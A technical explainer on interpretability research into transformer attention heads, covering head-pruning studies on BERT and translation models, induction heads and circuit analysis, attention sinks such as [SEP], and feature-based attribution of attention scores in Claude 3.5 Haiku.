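$L(x)$ is the model's error on an example $x$, and $\xi_h$ is a number that multiplies the output of head *h*, with 1 for on and 0 for off. A head's score is high if turning it down slightly would change the error a lot, on average over many examples. Starting with the lowest-scoring heads, Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model without noticeable loss, and about 40% of those in a BERT-base that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on MultiNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing more heads made performance drop sharply.

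In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied which heads remain when a translation model is trained to use fewer. They first looked for heads with recognisable roles among the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian model. They called a head positional if its largest weight went to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation clearly more often than picking the word at the best fixed distance. The best head for finding a verb's direct object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the fixed-distance method, a gap similar to the one found for BERT. Another head attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

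Next they multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} P(g_i \neq 0)$$

As Voita and colleagues raised $\lambda$, more gates closed. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with readable roles were the last to be removed. With 17 heads left, the model still had every role the researchers had identified.

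Michel and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged, so their results show how much a trained model depends on the heads they removed. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder, so the surviving heads could take over functions from the others, and some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well. Their result shows that ten encoder heads are enough for a good translation model, but not that the original model made no use of the other 38. It does suggest that positional and syntactic attention are useful enough to be preserved, whichever heads perform them. The finding also partly reflects selection, since Voita and colleagues had looked for roles especially among heads that another method had already ranked as important.

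Clark and colleagues drew on both studies to suggest that some of the heads they couldn't interpret may not need much explanation, because those heads have little effect. The evidence from BERT itself is more mixed.

### Are BERT's important heads the readable ones?

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from the GLUE collection and sorted its attention patterns. Many heads attended mainly to [CLS] and [SEP], to neighbouring words, or to both. Others spread their attention evenly over a sentence. Only the remaining patterns, which vary with the text, seemed likely to reflect richer linguistic relations. These made up 32% to 61% of the patterns, depending on the task, and less than half on most tasks. The share that reflects such relations could be lower still, because a pattern that varies with the text may not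 reflect any.

Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled each head in turn by making all its attention weights equal. On every task, disabling some heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer raised the score on one task by 3.2 points, though that task has one of the smallest datasets. They had found two heads that link a word such as *agitated* to the person who feels the emotion, and disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task.

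Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, compared the importance of BERT's heads with their readability. They fine-tuned BERT on nine GLUE tasks, five times each, with different random starting values for the final layer. Using Michel and colleagues' importance score, they then removed heads and other components for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. If the remaining heads held the linguistic knowledge a task requires, roughly the same heads should remain in every run. Instead, agreement among the five runs was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

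Some heads survived all five runs on a task, but they were no more likely than others to have one of the varied, potentially readable patterns. The correlation was 0.015, or 0.025 when Prasanna and colleagues accounted for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. Most of the consistently important heads had no potentially readable pattern.

This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, a less technical account by Rogers, attributes the contrast to different models and different methods of pruning and interpretation. Much of the contrast comes from how the studies classified attention to a neighbouring word. Voita and colleagues counted it as a readable role, while Prasanna and colleagues left it out of the potentially readable group, even though they found such patterns in many of their important heads. So the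 studies are compatible on positional heads, which seem to matter in both models. They differ on whether heads with more complex linguistic patterns matter more than the rest, and for BERT there is no sign that they do.

### Why removing one head reveals so little

Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that matter. If two heads both carry information from verbs to their objects and the model needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, but removing both would do serious damage. Kovaleva's laboratory raised this problem about its own experiments in a blog post republished by the website TOPBOTS. BERT may still have very important heads with meaningful patterns, but proving it would require disabling every possible combination of its 144 heads, about 2 × 10⁴³ in total.

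The importance score has the same weakness, since it measures the effect of turning down one head while all the others stay on. Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads have similarly low scores. A random selection of components, when fine-tuned again, also usually did about as well as an equally large selection of the highest-scoring ones. Either most components duplicate each other, or the score is too crude to tell them apart.

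Removing whole groups of similar heads avoids part of the problem. In *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020), removing all the diagonal heads, which attend to nearby words, made the larger version of BERT stop working on a reading-comprehension test. Removing all the heads in which every position attends to the same few tokens reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%. This is evidence that positional heads are important, which tests of single heads could easily miss.

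Redundancy may be a normal result of training. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a one-layer attention model that learns to find a signal among random tokens. All the heads first learn the same average signal, and later they separate and pick up finer distinctions. Heads that remain redundant add noise, because softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1 even if the head has nothing to contribute. If language models behave similarly, this could help explain why switching off a head sometimes improves BERT's score, but the theory covers a far simpler system.

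The choice of task also limits what the BERT results show. Most of these experiments measured performance on GLUE. Chen and colleagues' models did almost as well on GLUE as normal ones, even after training had suppressed their syntactic attention. A head could therefore be essential to how BERT processes grammar and still seem dispensable in these tests.

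## Do attention patterns reveal what a transformer computes?

Removing a head can show that a model depends on it, but not what the head does. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to work out what heads do from the model's weights. They studied small attention-only transformers with at most two layers, which predict the next token. They wrote that earlier work on heads had described attention patterns, whereas they wanted a complete account of how a model gets from its input to its output.

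### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head consists of two parts that work separately. The QK circuit combines the query and key maps and sets the attention weights. The OV circuit combines the value map with an output map, which converts the head's result into something the layer can add to a token's vector. If $x_i$ is the vector of token *i*, then

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

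where the softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The attention pattern depends only on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so two heads with identical patterns can write entirely different things. When *flight* attends to *prefer* in head 8-10, the head takes something from the verb's position, but this could be the verb's meaning, its tense or merely the fact that it is a verb. Clark and colleagues did not examine what the head writes.

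Elhage and colleagues describe an error that no attention pattern would show. A head in a one-layer model can make *mind* more likely after "keep ... in" and *bay* more likely after "keep ... at". In both cases the head attends to *keep*, and its output depends only on the token it attends to, so it also makes *bay* more likely after "keep ... in" and *mind* more likely after "keep ... at". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often.

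A head in one layer can also change the vectors from which heads in later layers compute their queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues concluded that attention patterns, though easy to interpret when heads act alone, can be misleading when heads act together.

### Induction heads

Their main example was the induction head, which continues repeated text. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and "Aunt" has just appeared again, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict "Sally" next.

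Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by two properties, which they measured on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it must make that token more likely as the next output. Only the first property is visible in an attention pattern. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that have the first property but make the attended token less likely, so they would look like induction heads if judged only by their attention patterns.

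The mechanism needs a second head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token, so the vector at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. The induction head's QK circuit then matches this record with the current "Aunt". The induction head's pattern is informative, but the earlier head's pattern seems to reflect only position. BERT has heads with that pattern too, and Olsson and colleagues cite the BERT paper as evidence that such heads are common across models. Some of BERT's positional heads could therefore be part of a more complex mechanism, but their patterns can't show whether they are.

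Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training and removed heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed just as the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads and do not show this jump, but one did when the researchers changed its keys so that it could form them. Removing the heads from small models made them much worse at using earlier text. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, so the broader hypothesis that induction heads account for most of this ability remained uncertain.

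In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how well simple rules can replace the attention patterns in two-layer models. Replacing the earlier head's pattern with exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of that head's benefit to prediction. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token preserved about 65%, and also covering longer matches raised this to about 75%. About a quarter of the induction head's benefit therefore depended on details that these rules left out, even though induction heads are among the best-understood kinds of head.

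### BERT's attention to [SEP]

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to the separator token [SEP], a pattern that has little to do with grammar. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so evenly spread attention would have given these two less than 2%.

Clark and colleagues speculated that attending to [SEP] is a no-op, because heads with a specific function attend to it where that function does not apply. In head 8-10, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when its function does not apply, and attending to [SEP] would be harmless. Another possible explanation, that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other tokens to use, fits the evidence less well. In that case [SEP] should attend widely, but in the heads concerned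 more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

To test the idea, they measured how strongly BERT's prediction error *L* responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the response to changes in that attention is very small. The formula for a head's output $o_i$ shows what this could mean:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

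The response is small if the value vector $v_j$ is short or if it points in a direction that barely affects the prediction, and the measurement doesn't distinguish these cases. It also changes one weight while keeping the others fixed. In a working head, less attention to [SEP] means more attention to other tokens, which could matter a great deal.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia texts and multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, measured after the output map. Suppose a word gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and a verb a weight of 0.1, and their vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3. [SEP] then contributes 0.09 and the verb 0.30, so the verb contributes more than three times as much with a ninth of the weight.

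Measured this way, [SEP] contributed little in BERT despite its large attention weights. Its vectors tended to be short where the weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that their results support the no-op interpretation. They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while attention weights have almost no relation to rarity (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words in a way that attention patterns do not show.

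The finding also affects how to read the accuracies for grammatical relations, which leave out [SEP] and [CLS]. If a head assigned 0.90 of an object's attention to [SEP], 0.04 to the verb and less to every other word, it would still count as correct. The accuracies measure how often the right word receives the most attention among ordinary words, not how much attention it receives.

### Attention sinks in later models

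Researchers now call tokens such as [SEP] attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reproduces Clark and colleagues' graph of attention to [SEP] as an early example. Sinks also occur in image models and in current language models, where the sink is usually the first token. In Llama and other widely used models, that token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation, which generalizes the no-op hypothesis, is that a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere.

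Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that attention sinks are unavoidable for one kind of task. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position. If a one-layer model's error is small enough, it must almost always give nearly all its attention to the first token at every position without the trigger. If it attended to ordinary tokens there instead, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, but the model needs the content of those vectors to compute the average at the trigger. The first token has no content, so attending to it avoids the conflict.

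For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one position. Ran-Milo also showed that a model can do the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function that does not force the attention weights to sum to 1. The theorems cover simplified models in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so they do not apply directly to BERT, though BERT's softmax also forces the weights to sum to 1.

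However, a sink can still affect the model's predictions. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the first token's value vectors tend to point slightly away from those of other tokens. The model's predictions became steadily worse as the researchers shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero.

The opposition could let the sink cancel what other tokens contribute through many small attention weights, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the other tokens have an average value of 1 and the sink has a value of −0.25. With 80% of the attention on the sink, the output is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. With all the attention on the sink, the output would be further from zero, at −0.25. The head is still close to a no-op, but by cancellation and not just by attending to a token with a short value vector.

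Direction therefore matters as well as length, but Kobayashi and colleagues' measure leaves it out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared several measures by removing the tokens that each measure ranked as most important, excluding sinks. Attention weights were the worst guide to which removals would harm predictions. Including vector length helped, and including direction as well worked best.

Sinks may also carry useful information. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that process video, audio and text together. They argue that a sink's value vector adds a shared signal to most tokens, because most tokens attend strongly to the same sink. In their tests, removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 improved results on two tasks by a combined 1.36%, while removing one with a score of 0.78 reduced them by 3.91%.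 How much a head attends to sinks is therefore a poor basis for judging it redundant.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink in the same image models. Some had very short value vectors, as a no-op requires. Others had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same content to every token, which the researchers call a broadcast. The attention patterns of the two kinds looked alike. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero made little difference, whereas removing a broadcast sink's contribution changed the model's internal vectors. Blocking attention to a no-op sink was disruptive, presumably because the attention then went to tokens with real content.

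In BERT, [SEP] has short vectors and attends narrowly, both of which suggest that attention to it is more likely a no-op than a broadcast. But neither Clark and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues intervened on the sink in this way, and averages over many heads could hide exceptions.

### Computation without a readable pattern

Attention to a sink can make an inactive head look active. Wen and colleagues' bracket-processing transformers show that an active layer can also look inactive. Attention in one layer is nearly random, but the model can use its value vectors to process the brackets instead of attending to the most recent open bracket, as a person might expect.

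Suppose the value vectors are (1, 0) for "(", (−1, 0) for ")", (0, 1) for "[" and (0, −1) for "]". After "( [ ]", a head that attends equally to all three brackets outputs (1/3, 0). The square brackets cancel out, and the result shows that a round bracket is still open. The attention weights don't show this, because they are all equal. With several open brackets, the model would also need their order, which an earlier layer could add to the vectors.

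A search for readable patterns can therefore miss heads that do important work, and an unreadable pattern is not evidence of an unimportant head.

### Explaining why a head attends

Even a correct and readable attention pattern doesn't show why the head attends where it does. Anthropic ran into this problem with attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal features lead to an output. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that corresponds to something recognisable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the graphs were useless for many prompts because they took attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence with "Aunt Sally", for example, the graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model had attended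 to that word rather than another.

Their solution was to break down the attention scores. If the vector at each token is approximately a sum of features, with directions $d_a$ and strengths $f_a$, then

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, (W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the features miss. Each term says how much one feature at the attending token and one at the attended token raise or lower the score. In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from what these heads used to compute their keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts.

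They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. Changing fewer than half as many was enough when they kept the other heads' patterns fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. The same kind of redundancy makes it hard to interpret the removal of single heads from BERT.

In another test, the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to *banana* when the colour fitted and others when it did not. Replacing yellow features with red ones in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern alone, because it connects the cause of the attention to its effect on an output, but it covers only a handful of prompts. The method also explains the score for only one pair of tokens at a time. Softmax makes tokens compete for attention, so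 a full explanation would have to cover why the other tokens scored lower, and the researchers still had to look for such effects by hand.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in a tool that shows a head's attention patterns on many texts and breaks down its QK and OV circuits into features. They used it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the patterns were more helpful for some heads than for others.

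| Head | What the patterns showed | What took further analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | *gleam* attends to the line break after *dream* | The head matches the "ee" sound and makes a line break more likely |
| Line width | Attention between line breaks, between parts of split words and between parts of years | For years, attention is strong only from 1000 to 1986 |
| Answer selection | Only a vague impression | The head seems to copy content that the model has marked as relevant |
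| Places | Attention between places and people | A country's name attends to a city that is not in that country |

To test their idea about the last head, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other. The same head had puzzled them by attending from *Ivory*, in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word *a* in a text about a trip to Zambia. They found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of *a*. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The pattern correctly showed which position the last head used, but the word at that position was irrelevant.

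Luger and colleagues concluded that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. This is a reason to be cautious about labels such as "direct-object head", because Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads for grammar only on newspaper sentences and a fixed list of relations. In their results, head 4-10 is the best head for both passive auxiliaries and noun modifiers. Its accuracy on each relation isn't enough to tell whether it has several separate functions or a single broader one, such as linking a word to the main word that follows it.
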